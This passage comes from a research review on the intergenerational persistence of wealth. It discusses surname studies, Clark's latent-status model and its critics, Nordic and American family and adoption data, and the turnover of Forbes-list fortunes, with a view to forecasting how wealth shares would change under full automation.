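The formula used earlier gives a half-life of about 120 years for the logarithm of the advantage. If *b* were 0.5, roughly what studies of Italian parents and children find today, the remaining elasticity would be about two millionths.

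Because *b* is the nineteenth root of the earnings elasticity, even a large change in the elasticity changes *b* only slightly. More than half of the surnames recorded in 1427 had no match in 2011, and those families may have fared differently. Barone and Mocetti therefore tested the pessimistic assumption that all of them had completely lost their original position. The elasticity dropped to 0.016, which still implies a *b* of 0.80.

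The constant rate is a simplifying assumption, and the researchers give evidence against it. Using a method developed by Güell and colleagues, they measured how much more of the variation in incomes real surnames explain than randomly assigned ones. Surnames explained considerably more in 1427 than in 2005, which suggests that family background once mattered more, although the two sets of records are not fully comparable. If persistence was 0.5 in the last generation and had been falling toward that level over the twentieth century, it must have been about 0.91 in the first fifteen generations to produce the elasticity they observe. The possible reasons they mention for the decline include mass schooling, the welfare state and the lower inequality of industrial societies.

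If noise lowers today's estimate of 0.5, a latent status that persists at between 0.8 and 0.9 could explain the Florentine result with no change in mobility. A direct influence of grandparents would also help explain it, since it lowers the parent–child elasticity required in earlier centuries from 0.91 to about 0.63. Barone and Mocetti say that they cannot tell these explanations apart. The difference matters for a forecast because the explanations differ on whether elites now lose their position much faster than they did before industrialisation.

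### Linked relatives in England, 1600–2022

Clark (2023), in *The inheritance of social status*, later tried to measure latent persistence without surname averages. He used a database of 422,374 people in England, compiled mostly by amateur genealogists who try to trace every holder of a chosen rare surname. Because the database records who is related to whom, he could calculate how similar relatives are, from siblings to fourth cousins. The correlation in house value, for example, is 0.34 for siblings, 0.21 for first cousins, 0.14 for second cousins and 0.08 for fourth cousins.

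Clark estimates that each step away in the family tree multiplies the correlation between relatives by about 0.79. He gets similar figures for occupation, higher education, literacy and several other measures, and for people born in the eighteenth century as well as the twentieth. Wealth at death persists more strongly, at 0.84 for people born in 1780–1859 and 0.86 for those born in 1860–1919. These figures exceed the 0.70–0.75 from the probate study and would give a half-life of 120 to 140 years instead of about 70. They may be too high for families in general, because a paternal grandfather's wealth predicts a grandchild's three times as strongly as a maternal grandfather's, and Clark acknowledges that genealogies that follow the male line exaggerate the persistence of wealth.

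Clark's explanation made the article controversial. The pattern of correlations fits a formula that the statistician Ronald Fisher derived in 1918 for genetic traits when people marry partners like themselves. Clark suggests that social status may be mainly genetic, but concedes that his data cannot prove it. Lala and Feldman, in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024), object that he leaves cultural transmission out of the model. Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, reanalysed his data and found that occupational status correlated at 0.72 with the father's wealth among people born in 1780–1859. Parents pass on money, homes and connections to the same children who inherit their genes, so the fit to Fisher's formula cannot distinguish genetic from social inheritance. Clark (2025), in *Hereditarian Fallacies?*, replies with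 further evidence that he considers consistent with genetic inheritance but not with cultural transmission.

The rate of persistence does not depend on who is right about genes, but Benning and colleagues also dispute Clark's claim that this rate has been constant. They found that parent–child correlations in his own data generally declined over time. Clark's model allows for this, because the correlation falls if status becomes noisier (a lower θ), even if *b* stays the same. Benning and colleagues reply that he never justifies replacing the established measure of mobility with *b*.

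They also show that Clark counted the same people many times. In one sample, his 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins come from only 1,878 people. When they used one pair per surname, the correlations between distant cousins rose sharply. On its own, that correction would make status look more persistent, so it casts doubt on the precision of the 0.79 estimate, but not obviously on a high value.

### The dispute over surname averages

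In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), Clark extended the surname method to countries as different as Sweden, India, Chile and China. *Of Tax, Crime, and Happiness*, a review of research on inequality, quotes his claim of a "universal constant" of about 0.75. It also recounts his example of families with Norman surnames, who were heavily over-represented at Oxford and Cambridge in the twelfth century and still slightly so in the late twentieth. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Clark writes that elite surnames can take ten to fifteen generations, or 300 to 450 years, to become average.

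Critics doubt that surname results describe individual families. Chetty, Hendren and colleagues argue in *Where Is the Land of Opportunity?* (2014) that distinctive surnames identify ethnic or racial groups, and that Clark therefore measures how fast those groups converge. Suppose the gap between a rich community and the rest of the country persists at 0.9 per generation, while children inherit only 0.4 of their parents' distance from their own community's average. If surnames mark the community, a study of surname averages will find a *b* of 0.9, even though a family that is rich by its community's standards loses most of that extra advantage in one generation. In *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* (2018), Torche and Corvalan make a similar objection to inferring individual persistence from grouped data. Solon warns of upward bias whenever the grouping is both inherited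 and related to the outcome.

The size of this upward bias seems to depend on how common the surnames are. According to Barone and Mocetti, Chetty and colleagues found a significant bias in American data only for surnames with more than 20,000 holders, and almost none for those with 100 or fewer. Clark and Cummins's surnames had at most 40 holders in 1881. This weakens the objection to their estimates, but it also raises a problem for their explanation that averaging over a surname removes the effect of luck. If it does, even rare surnames should give noticeably higher persistence estimates than linked parents and children, unless each name has too few holders for the luck to cancel out.

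Sampling can also bias estimates in either direction. Santavirta and Stuhler (2024), in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, compared name-based methods using Finnish records and American censuses, and found that how to interpret the estimates depends on how much the parent and child samples overlap. Estimates tend to be too high if the surname average includes the actual parents of the children in the sample, and too low if it covers only other people with the same name. The Florentine study falls between these two cases, and Barone and Mocetti accept that the direction of its bias can't be known in advance.

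Other researchers have tested the latent-status model without surnames. If wealth, income, education and occupation are all noisy measures of one underlying trait, combining several of them should cancel much of the noise and bring even a parent–child estimate close to 0.75. *Is the Simple Law of Mobility Really a Law?* (Vosters 2018) combined such measures in American data, and the estimates rose little. *The Transmission of Inequality Across Multiple Generations* (Braun and Stuhler 2018) found that status in German families was more persistent than parent–child estimates imply, but that persistence was below 0.75 and varied over time.

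Clark and Cummins reply that the errors in their surname groups should all make persistence look weaker than it is. The groups include people who left no children and wives who took the name on marriage, and some of the people in one period are not the parents of those in the next. They also argue that most of the names, unlike Rothschild, carry no social signal, so holders are unlikely to have gained much from the name itself. They agree that ethnic and religious groups should converge slowly, at a *b* of 0.7 or more, but they think this happens because luck averages out in any large group, which would make the critics' finding another instance of latent status. Clark adds that he finds about the same persistence among linked relatives as in his surname averages.

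None of these objections applies to the evidence from linked grandparents, which does not use surname averages. The case for a single value of 0.75 in every society is much weaker. It rests mainly on surnames that researchers selected because their holders were unusually rich or poor, and the German and American tests go against it.

### From average members to a group's share

A surname study follows the average holder of a name, whose wealth can differ from that of the whole group. For example, when a rich man left only daughters, his money usually went to people with other surnames, so his surname would look poorer even if his descendants stayed just as rich. The number of rich and prosperous surnames in Clark and Cummins's sample fell from 181 to 139 over the period as names died out, and any wealth that had left those families through marriage no longer appears under their names.

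The earliest probate values also left out land and buildings. An earl with £2 million in farmland and £50,000 in shares and furniture would have been recorded at £50,000. The rich surnames' figure of 187 times the average in 1858–87 therefore covers only part of their wealth, and it is not strictly comparable with later figures, which include more kinds of property.

The fall to 3.8 times average describes how the wealth of a typical Bazalgette or Courtauld changed relative to that of a typical Brown. Clark and Cummins do not calculate what fraction of England's wealth these families held, which would require adding up all their estates, including land and wealth passed through daughters, and dividing by the national total.

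## Family records and adoption studies over two to four generations

Records that link parents to their sons and daughters let researchers follow wealth that surname studies lose track of through marriage. The Nordic countries have some of the most complete records because their tax and family registers identify each resident by the same personal number. These records cover only a few generations, but they are detailed enough to help separate the wealth children receive from the wealth they earn.

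### Parents and children

Danish banks and other institutions report people's assets and debts to the tax authority. Boserup, Kopczuk and Kreiner (2014), in *Stability and persistence of intergenerational wealth formation*, used these reports to compare the wealth of almost 1.2 million people in 2009–11 with that of their parents in 1997–99. They ranked everyone against others of the same age, since people in their twenties usually own less than people in their fifties.

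The rank correlation between parents and children was 0.24. Children of parents at the 90th percentile averaged about the 60th, and children of parents at the 10th averaged about the 40th. Individual children varied widely around these averages. A quarter of those with parents at the 10th percentile were above the 60th.

Ranks suit these data because negative wealth has no logarithm, and nearly half the children had debts larger than their recorded assets, which exclude pensions. Among families with positive wealth in both generations, the elasticity was 0.27.

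Estimates for Sweden and the United States are higher. *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility and the Role of Inheritance* (Adermon, Lindahl and Waldenström, 2018) found rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 in Sweden. *Generations of Advantage* (Pfeffer and Killewald, 2018) used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968, and found that children whose parents ranked 10 percentiles higher ranked about 4 percentiles higher themselves. *Wealth Mobility in the United States* (Van Langenhove, 2026) used the same survey through 2021 and found correlations of 0.34 to 0.39.

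Van Langenhove reports that Pfeffer and Killewald's correlation also rises with the children's age, from 0.33 at ages 25–34 to 0.44 at ages 55–64. Inheritance is one likely reason, since in Denmark the correlation was considerably higher among people whose parents had both died between the two measurements. The main Danish figure comes from people aged 21 to 51 whose parents were both still alive, so it probably understates how much advantage families eventually pass on.

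Persistence may also be rising. Van Langenhove finds that the correlation at ages 40–44 is 45 per cent higher for Americans born in the late 1970s than for those born around 1960. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the survey did not ask about total wealth before 1984, and Van Langenhove had to predict earlier wealth from house values and other information. But wealth recorded directly in later years shows the same trend.

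### Grandparents and great-grandparents

If grandparents' wealth mattered only through parents' wealth, the grandparent–grandchild correlation would equal the parent–child correlation squared. All the modern studies above can test this, and *Multigenerational Transmission of Wealth* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2023) tests it for fifteenth-century Florence.

Florentine tax assessments often listed a household head's first name and surname, along with the names of the father and grandfather. Belloc and colleagues could therefore link Niccolò Bandini, who appears in 1480, to his father Bartolomeo in 1457 and his grandfather Sandro in 1427. They ranked households by real estate, the only asset that all three assessments recorded.

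| Place | Parent–child correlation | Grandparent–grandchild correlation if only parents mattered | Measured grandparent–grandchild correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (three-generation sample) | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Sweden | 0.3–0.4 | 0.09–0.16 | 0.1–0.2 |
| United States (Pfeffer and Killewald) | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Florence, 1427–80 | 0.48–0.49 | 0.24 | about 0.44 |

The measured correlation is clearly higher than multiplication predicts everywhere except Sweden, where the ranges overlap. Adermon and colleagues found only a weak link between Swedish grandparents' and grandchildren's wealth after accounting for the parents' wealth. In Denmark the link was much stronger. Among people whose parents were equally wealthy, those with grandparents in the richest fifth ranked about 9 percentiles above those with grandparents in the poorest fifth.

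These results test Clark's latent-status model without relying on surnames. In that model, dividing the grandparent correlation by the parent correlation cancels out the effect of luck and leaves the persistence of latent status. This ratio is about 0.73 for Denmark and 0.59 for the United States, and Belloc and colleagues calculate about 0.7 for Sweden. These values are close to Clark's 0.75 or somewhat below it. As in the English data, direct help from grandparents could raise them.

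With the conversion used earlier, the Danish elasticity of 0.27 means that a family with ten times average wealth loses about 10 per cent a year relative to the average, while a latent persistence of 0.73 means it loses 2.4 per cent. In the latent-status model, most of that difference is luck, which would have to last for years, because Boserup and colleagues got almost the same correlation whether they measured wealth in one year or averaged it over seven.

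Belloc and colleagues tried to distinguish latent status from direct help. A Florentine grandfather who was over 57 in 1427 had probably died before he could have much contact with a grandchild who headed a household in 1480, yet his wealth still predicted the grandchild's. Direct gifts should also matter less in large families, where more grandchildren share them, but the researchers found no such clear pattern. Both results favour latent status. Evidence on a fourth generation, from a 1403 register of forced loans, is weaker. Great-grandparents' wealth had a clear effect in comparisons of whole surname groups, but not in the small sample of individually linked descendants.

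They then used their estimates to simulate how long an advantage would last:

- If only parents matter, the correlation practically disappears after about seven generations.
- If grandparents also have a direct effect, it lasts about 13 generations.
- If families pass on latent status, it is still positive after 19 generations.

In the latent-status simulation, the correlation after *m* generations is about 0.54 × 0.895^*m*, or roughly 0.07 after 19. This is a little below the 0.08 to 0.12 that Barone and Mocetti found for wealth ranks between 1427 and 2011. However, the 0.895 has a standard error of 0.25, so the true value could easily be much lower. If it were 0.75 and the 0.54 were unchanged, the correlation after 19 generations would be only 0.002. Latent status could therefore explain six centuries of persistence in Florence, but the data are too imprecise to confirm this.

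### The richest families

At the very top, Danish wealth is much more persistent than the overall correlation suggests. Boserup and colleagues found that 18 per cent of children whose parents were in the richest 1 per cent were also in the richest 1 per cent, 18 times the proportion expected by chance. The equivalent figure for income was below 5 per cent. In the younger three-generation sample, 13 per cent of children with top-1-per-cent parents were in the top 1 per cent, compared with 26 per cent of those whose grandparents had been there too.

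Even so, 82 per cent of the children of the richest Danes were outside the top 1 per cent, although many could still inherit. Turnover is also high in the American top 10 per cent. Van Langenhove finds that 25 to 34 per cent of children from these families stay in the top 10 per cent, depending on the age at which they are compared, and 21 to 29 per cent fall into the bottom half. The Florentine estimates imply that about a third of children stayed in the top 10 per cent, similar to the rate in modern America.

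Over three generations, American families lose positions at the top faster than they escape from the bottom. Only 14 to 18 per cent of grandchildren of the richest tenth are in the richest tenth in their early thirties. Van Langenhove suggests that business ownership is part of the reason, since rich families are more likely to have their money in a single risky firm. The survey behind these figures includes too few very rich households to show what happens in the top 1 per cent. Its average household wealth is 44 per cent of the average in the Survey of Consumer Finances, another American survey.

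A child who drops from the top 1 per cent to the 98th percentile may still own many times as much as a typical person. The top group's share of wealth can also fall without any rich family losing money. Boserup, Kopczuk and Kreiner found in a separate study that, after Danes received bequests, the share of the richest 1 per cent fell by 6 percentage points from 31 per cent, even though absolute gaps in wealth among the other 98 per cent or so widened. A bequest of $50,000 doubles the wealth of an heir who has $50,000, while an heir with $5 million would need to inherit another $5 million to double theirs.

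### Adopted children

Ordinary parent–child correlations combine the effects of genes, upbringing and money. Adoption studies remove the genetic link. *Why Do Wealthy Parents Have Wealthy Children?* (Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning, 2021) covers 2,254 people born in South Korea between 1965 and 1986 and adopted by Norwegian couples before they were 19 months old.

This group is useful because the adoption agencies assigned children to richer and poorer families almost at random. Norwegian couples had to pass a review, but they could not choose a child's sex or family background. The Korean agency then assigned infants to approved couples in the order their applications arrived. The researchers also confirmed that the infants' age and sex were unrelated to the adoptive parents' wealth, income and education.

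In Norway, adoptees had on average $2,250 more wealth in 2012–14 for each extra $10,000 that their adoptive parents owned in 1994–96. Among Norwegians raised by their biological parents, the difference was $5,750. The correlations between parents' and children's wealth ranks were closer together, at 0.16 for adoptees and 0.24 for the others. If parents treat adopted and biological children alike, upbringing and gifts therefore account for about two-fifths of the link between biological parents' wealth and their children's when it is measured in dollars, and two-thirds when it is measured in ranks.

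Unequal treatment of adopted and biological children could exaggerate the role of genes, but the evidence for it is weak. Norwegian law reserves part of every estate for equal division among children, adopted or not. The researchers also found a gap in families with both adopted and biological children. Each extra $10,000 of parental wealth was associated with $2,760 more for adoptees and $4,680 more for biological children, although these figures are imprecise because the sample had only 515 adoptees. For wealth, at least, the results count against a purely genetic version of Clark's explanation, which would predict no link between adoptees' wealth and that of the parents who raised them.

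Evidence from Sweden supports the same conclusion. Black and colleagues (2020) studied children adopted within the country by Swedish couples, and used information about the biological parents to allow for inherited differences. Belloc and colleagues report the study's wealth correlation as 0.27, not far below the 0.3 to 0.4 for Swedish families in general. Adoption within a country is a less reliable experiment, though, because agencies may match children to couples, and some couples adopt relatives. Fagereng and colleagues found that in adoptions within Norway, the children's age and sex varied with the adoptive parents' education and income.

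The Norwegian study also examined how richer adoptive parents made their children richer. Four measured factors (education, income, a degree in finance or business, and gifts and bequests) accounted for about 37 per cent of the effect. Gifts and bequests alone accounted for about a third of the whole effect. An extra $10,000 of parental wealth added only about 0.01 years to the adoptees' schooling and had no detectable effect on their income.

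That leaves 63 per cent unexplained. Some of it may come from habits of saving and investing. Adoptees whose parents held 10 percentage points more of their financial wealth in shares and equity funds held about 1.5 points more of their own there. Inheritance will probably contribute more over time, since the adoptees were only 36 on average in 2014 and many of their parents were probably still alive.

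### Inherited assets and earning ability

Full automation would affect these channels differently. A talent for surgery that runs in a family would no longer bring in money once machines did all the surgery, and neither would an expensive education. Shares and land would still pay their owners. How much of today's persistence would survive therefore depends partly on how much of it comes from assets rather than earnings.

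Three studies divide the persistence of wealth into parts, though they measure slightly different things. Adermon and colleagues divide the parent–child wealth correlation in Sweden, and Fagereng and colleagues divide the effect of having richer adoptive parents in Norway. Binder, Risch and Voorheis (2026), in *Housing Capital and Intergenerational Mobility in the United States*, look only at the value of homes. They linked 3.4 million American parents' homes in 2000 to the homes their children owned around 2021, when the children were 39 on average. The rank correlation was 0.43 for housing, compared with 0.29 for labour income.

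| Study | Gifts, bequests or other direct help | Children's earnings or education | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, all wealth | at least 50% | about 25% | up to 25% |
| United States, housing | 54% | 40% | 6% (saving more of their earnings as housing) |
| Norway, adoptees | 33% | about 4% | 63% (unexplained) |

The American figure of 54 per cent is the share of the link that remains when comparing people with the same earnings. If two nurses earn the same salary but only one has parents with a valuable house, that nurse is likely to own more housing. Most of the parents were still alive, so the difference did not come mainly from inheriting their estates. The 54 per cent would include the effect of parents helping with a deposit, but also of knowing how to get a good mortgage. In Denmark, Boserup and colleagues also found that earnings explained little of the correlation, which barely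 changed when they compared people with similar incomes.

Some American evidence gives inheritance a smaller role. Van Langenhove estimates that even in families that stay at the top, gifts and inheritances are only about 10 per cent of children's lifetime resources at the start of working life, though the figure reaches 31 per cent for the wealthiest by the end. In a companion paper on transfers, Van Langenhove (2026) concludes that family background and early support from parents probably matter more, because some people were already wealthy before they received any recorded transfer. Russell Sage Foundation's *Wealth Transmission Across Three Generations*, a summary of Pfeffer and Killewald's work, also emphasises indirect routes such as education and home ownership. Early support is hard to classify because parents who pay university fees are using their assets to raise their children's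 earnings.

Wages help rich families stay rich, but they also let other people overtake them. Suppose Anna inherits $400,000 and Ben inherits $100,000. If Anna saves $100,000 from her wages over her career and Ben saves $500,000, Ben ends up richer, with $600,000 to her $500,000 before investment returns. Without wages, and with equal returns and equal rates of spending, Anna would always have four times as much as Ben. Ending paid work could therefore make the ranking of human families more rigid, even though it would remove one of the ways rich parents help their children. This is why subtracting the quarter of the Swedish correlation that comes from earnings and education would not give the persistence to expect under full automation.

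## Rich lists and the turnover of the largest fortunes

Household surveys miss most of the largest fortunes, but magazines list their owners by name. *Forbes* has published its list of the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982, so researchers can follow some families for more than three decades. Turnover is high, but a family can leave the list without becoming poorer relative to the rest of the country.

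### The Forbes families of 1982

Arnott and colleagues grouped the people on the first list into 297 families, only 69 of which were on the 2014 list. When a family dropped out, they assumed that its wealth fell that year by the average loss among families that lost money, and then stopped following it. On that basis, the 1982 fortunes grew about sixfold in 32 years, or 5.9 per cent a year.

They compared this with a portfolio of 60 per cent American shares and 40 per cent bonds. An investor who spent nothing and paid no tax would have made 11 per cent a year and multiplied the starting sum by 28. The families fell behind this investor by about 5 points a year, enough to halve their relative wealth every 15 years. (Arnott and colleagues call the 11 per cent a real return, but both figures include inflation.)

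This shortfall does not mean that the 1982 families' wealth grew more slowly than other owners' wealth, because other owners also spend money and pay taxes. Zheng finds that total American household wealth grew by 5.7 per cent a year between 1986 and 2018. The periods differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that the 1982 families roughly kept their share of the country's wealth.

The lists also do not show how much of the shortfall came from each of Arnott and colleagues' ten drains, and their figure of 1 point a year for each is only an illustration. On returns, they cite Kinnel's finding that mutual fund investors earned 2.8 points a year less than the funds themselves, largely because they bought past winners. That finding describes ordinary savers, so it is not evidence that the rich invest worse than everyone else.

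Arnott and colleagues also found that the families on a given year's list held, on average, less than half of the list's wealth 23 years later, a loss of 3 per cent a year relative to the list. Over roughly the same period, however, Zheng estimates that the list's share of all household wealth rose from 0.9 per cent in 1986 to 2.8 per cent in 2018, an increase of about 3.5 per cent a year. A family that lost 3 per cent a year relative to the list would therefore have slightly increased its share of the country's wealth.

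Older fortunes did much worse. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the fortunes of the 25 to 30 richest families on lists from 1918, 1930, 1957 and 1968 shrank by 4.0, 5.7, 5.5 and 7.8 per cent a year, respectively, relative to GDP per person up to 2014. At these rates, a fortune halves relative to GDP per person every 9 to 17 years. The losses would be about a percentage point a year larger relative to total GDP, which is a closer guide to a family's share, because the population was growing.

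*The Oligarchy Virus* estimates that the du Ponts, who owned a chemical company and a large stake in General Motors, held at least 1 per cent of all American wealth in 1929 but only 0.1 per cent in 1982. Their share fell by an average of at least 4.3 per cent a year.

### Existing fortunes and replacements

Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, an early version of his study of top wealth shares, measured the three parts of a top share's growth. He tracked a fixed fraction of American households, equal to the richest 400 in 2017. Their share of wealth had grown by 3.9 per cent a year since 1983:

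- Existing fortunes grew faster than the economy, which added 1.9 points. This average includes people who dropped out during the year.
- Replacement added 2.3 points. A newcomer adds the difference between their wealth and that of the last person in the group. Someone who drops out is replaced by a richer person, which adds the difference between those two fortunes.
- Deaths and population growth subtracted 0.3 points.

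The richest group's share of wealth can rise through changes in its membership, even when its original members lose money. Suppose a country has $100 billion, and its four richest people own $10 billion, $10 billion, $9 billion and $9 billion. A year later, the first two have $14 billion and $5 billion, the other two have $13 billion and $6 billion, and total wealth is unchanged. The two richest people now own 27 per cent of the wealth, up from 20 per cent, although the original pair's share has fallen to 19 per cent.

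The size of this effect depends on how widely fortunes vary in their growth. In Gomez's simplest model, replacement adds

½ × (ζ − 1) × ν²

to the growth of the top share each year. Here ν is the standard deviation of yearly wealth growth among rich households, leaving out movements they all share. The tail index, ζ, is lower when wealth is more concentrated at the top. With ν at about 27 per cent and ζ at about 1.5, the formula gives roughly 2 per cent a year, close to the measured 2.3. Greater concentration weakens the effect because newcomers have further to climb.

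Gomez (2023), in *Supplement to "Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares"*, repeated the exercise for billionaires in China and Russia. In each country, he followed a top group that contained 50 billionaires in 2010.

| Yearly change, 2010–17 | Existing fortunes | Replacement | Deaths and population growth | Top share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +3.1% | +1.4% | −1.4% | +3.1% |
| China | −2.5% | +4.2% | −0.8% | +1.0% |
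| Russia | +6.9% | +1.1% | 0.0% | +8.0% |

In China, the top group's share of wealth rose even though its existing fortunes grew by only 9.1 per cent a year, while wealth per person grew by 11.9 per cent. The figures for existing fortunes are imprecise because they cover only seven years and a few dozen people in China and Russia.

Gomez updates the group every year, so even the American figure of 1.9 per cent a year does not show how a fixed set of families fared over several decades. Zheng kept following the same families after they left the list, and found that their wealth grew by 6.3 per cent a year, only 0.6 percentage points faster than all household wealth. Growth at that rate would have raised the list's share from 0.9 per cent in 1986 to 1.1 per cent in 2018, but the share actually rose to 2.8 per cent.

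The two results differ partly because new fortunes grow faster than old ones. Zheng estimates that the annual growth rate of a group of families' wealth falls by about 0.2 percentage points for every five years since the group joined the list. An annually updated list keeps replacing older fortunes with younger ones, so its yearly growth rates overstate how fast the wealth of any fixed set of owners would grow.

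Replacement has also slowed. Gomez found that its contribution fell from 3.0 points a year in 1983–93 to 1.4 in 2005–16, as fortunes became less volatile and more concentrated. Fernholz and Hagler found that the correlation between families' ranks five years apart rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, though they caution that the rise may simply reflect a more reliable list.

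### Inherited and new fortunes

Researchers disagree about whether heirs keep their wealth better than founders. Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017), in *The enduring importance of family wealth*, studied who stayed on the Forbes 400 between 1982 and 2013. According to Böckler Impuls (2016), a German research newsletter, they found that newer fortunes were more likely to drop off the list, even after allowing for their size and the owner's age. Of the factors they examined, parents' wealth had the strongest influence on whether someone stayed. Beckert (2022), in *Durable Wealth*, reviews research and similarly concludes that families can often keep very high positions over many generations.

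Arnott and colleagues found the opposite pattern in growth rates. Among people who had ranked in the top 30, founders lost 1.1 per cent a year relative to the average fortune on the list, the second generation lost 3.2 per cent, and the third generation lost 6 per cent.

Both findings can be true, because Korom and colleagues measured the risk of leaving the list, not the average growth of fortunes. Suppose ten founders and ten heirs each have $2 billion, and the list's cut-off is $1.5 billion. Six founders' fortunes fall to $1 billion and the other four rise to $6 billion, while every heir's fortune rises to $2.2 billion. Most founders leave the list and all the heirs stay, yet the founders' combined wealth has grown by 50 per cent and the heirs' by 10 per cent.

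Growth in combined wealth is the relevant measure for forecasting the human-owned share. The list's share of household wealth grew by about 3.5 per cent a year, so the second generation's wealth roughly kept pace with the country's, while the third generation's fell behind by about 2.5 per cent a year. The third-generation figure is based on very few people, all of whom stayed on the list, so it could understate the true loss.

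### The missing billionaires

Haghani and White (2023), in *The Missing Billionaires*, compare the number of billionaires today with the number that the rich families of 1900 could have produced. According to TXK Today's *Where Are All the Billionaires?*, the calculation starts from about 4,000 American millionaires in 1900. It follows a family with $5 million that invests in American shares, spends 2 per cent of its wealth each year and has 16 descendant households today. Mercer Advisors, a wealth-management firm, reports that if only a quarter of those families had invested this way, there would now be more than 16,000 billionaires, even after taxes, compared with the roughly 730 that *Forbes* counted in 2022.

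For all 16 households to have $1 billion, the original $5 million must grow to $16 billion. That takes growth of about 6.8 per cent a year for 122 years, after spending and taxes. Small changes in the assumptions make a very large difference:

| Change to the calculation | Wealth of each household in 2022 |
|---|---|
| None | $1 billion |
| Return half a point lower | about $540 million |
| Wealth grows only as fast as American GDP (about 5.9% a year) | about $340 million |
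| Family starts with $1 million | $200 million |
| Family spends 4% a year | about $87 million |

Each change in the table reduces the number of billionaires per family from 16 to none. The third row matters most because a family whose wealth had only kept pace with the economy would have no billionaire descendants, so the absence of billionaires does not show that old families lost their share. The $5 million starting point is also generous, since many of the 4,000 presumably had much less.

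In *The Missing Billionaires*, a summary from their investment firm, Elm Wealth, Haghani and White mainly blame the loss of family fortunes on poor decisions about risk and spending. They argue that many families chose reasonable investments but put too much money into each. A fortune that rises by 50 per cent one year and falls by 50 per cent the next loses a quarter of its value, although its average return is zero. In general, risk lowers a typical investor's growth rate by about half the variance of the returns. With Gomez's figure of 27 per cent for the volatility of individual fortunes, the reduction is about 3.6 percentage points a year. For the same average return, that reduction would leave each household in a typical family with about $12 million instead of $1 billion.

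Spending can make this worse. A family with $100 million that spends $2 million a year uses 2 per cent of its wealth. If a bad investment halves the fortune and the family still spends $2 million a year to keep its houses and staff, the share rises to 4 per cent.

Concentrating investments too heavily mostly affects how wealth is divided within a group, though. If a thousand families each bet on a different company, most end up far behind the market and a few end up enormously rich, but their expected combined wealth is the same as if they had spread their money. Humanity as a whole owns nearly every company, so this explanation for the decline of individual families gives little reason to expect the human share to fall, but overspending would still reduce it.

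### Biases in the lists

The cut-off can distort estimates in either direction. A study that includes only families who stay on the list will underestimate losses. In Arnott and colleagues' data, the fortunes of the 69 surviving families grew by about 8.3 per cent a year, compared with 5.9 per cent for all 297 families. *Who is in equilibrium?* (2024) describes the same problem in the *Forbes* list of billionaires, where a bad year's return is missing from the data if it takes someone below $1 billion.

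Researchers can largely correct for this over a single year. In 2011–17, when *Forbes* reported the wealth of people who had just dropped off its list, Gomez found that they had lost 28 per cent on average. His method for estimating such losses in earlier years gave 26 per cent, and the difference changed his figure for existing fortunes by only 0.05 percentage points a year.

Treating every departure from a rich list as a loss makes decline look too fast. The cut-off for the Forbes 400 rose from $75 million in 1982 to about $1.5 billion in 2014, or almost 10 per cent a year. A family near the bottom of the list could see its fortune grow as fast as the country's total wealth and still drop off. *Wealth rheology* (2021), which compares lists of the 100 richest people in Poland, Germany, the United States and the world, gives anyone missing from a list a random rank below 100th, so its rank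 correlations cannot distinguish someone who slipped to 101st place from someone who went bankrupt.

Division among heirs adds to this bias. The du Ponts had 25 places on the 1982 list and none from 1999 on, but their combined fortune may still have been very large. Arnott and colleagues calculate that the Rockefellers lost 97 per cent of their wealth relative to GDP per person between 1918 and 2014. The 2014 figure includes only David Rockefeller, the one family member still on the list, although he had hundreds of relatives. Searching by surname can also miss the descendants of daughters who changed their names.

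Selecting people when their luck is at its peak also exaggerates their later losses, as it probably did for the rich English surnames. Zheng cites Richard Adams, who was on the list from 1997 to 2000 with a fortune that peaked at $1.4 billion, and fell off when technology shares crashed. The families listed around 2001 were the only group in Zheng's data whose share of national wealth fell. Random errors in the magazine's estimates could have a similar effect, but Gomez finds them too small to matter much.

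Hidden wealth has a less certain effect. If families move money into trusts that journalists cannot trace, old fortunes will seem to shrink faster than they do, but growth rates are unaffected if the hidden fraction stays constant. Gomez cites research that found tax returns valued the estates of people on the list at about half of what *Forbes* had estimated. Either figure could be wrong, but his results would not change if the error were always the same proportion of wealth.

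Zheng's method probably makes losses look too small. When he had no direct estimate for a family that had left the list, he assumed its wealth had changed in proportion to the value of its homes. Someone who lost a company but kept a mansion would therefore look richer than they were.

### The range of growth gaps

In this table, a positive growth gap means that the group lost ground.

| Group | Period | Compared with | Growth gap per year |
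|---|---|---|---|
| Richest Americans, updated yearly | since 1983 | US household wealth | −1.9% |
| Fixed set of Forbes 400 families | 1986–2018 | US household wealth | −0.6% |
| Third-generation American heirs | 1982–2013 | US household wealth | about 2.5% |
| Chinese billionaires | 2010–17 | wealth per person | 2.5% |
| Du Pont family | 1929–82 | US wealth | at least 4.3% |
| Richest American families of 1918 | to 2014 | GDP per person | 4.0% |
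| Richest American families of 1968 | to 2014 | GDP per person | 7.8% |

The lists support a gap of about −2 to 5 per cent a year. The negative figures come from a period when share prices rose exceptionally fast, which favoured people who owned companies. The highest figure is less reliable because Arnott and colleagues stop tracking a family when it disappears from the lists, often just after heavy losses or the division of an estate. At a constant gap of 5 per cent, a human share of 99 per cent would fall to 50 per cent in about 92 years.

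New technology alone might produce a gap within this range. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* estimates that corporate innovation, after research costs, has added about 2 per cent a year to American household wealth since 1975. If all of that had gone to newcomers, existing owners would have lost about 2 per cent of their share each year. But existing owners hold many of the innovating companies, so they receive part of the gain.

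More recent list data come from Norway, where the magazine *Kapital* ranks the 400 richest people. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) assembles records for 569 people who appeared on the list between 2011 and 2025, of whom 169 were no longer on it in 2025. The true number of departures is probably higher, because the magazine's website keeps past records only for current members, so the researchers had to rely on pages they had saved earlier for those who had left. Some of the 169 had died or been reclassified by the editors, so the count measures turnover on the list rather than families' loss of wealth.

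## Elites after confiscation, war and revolution

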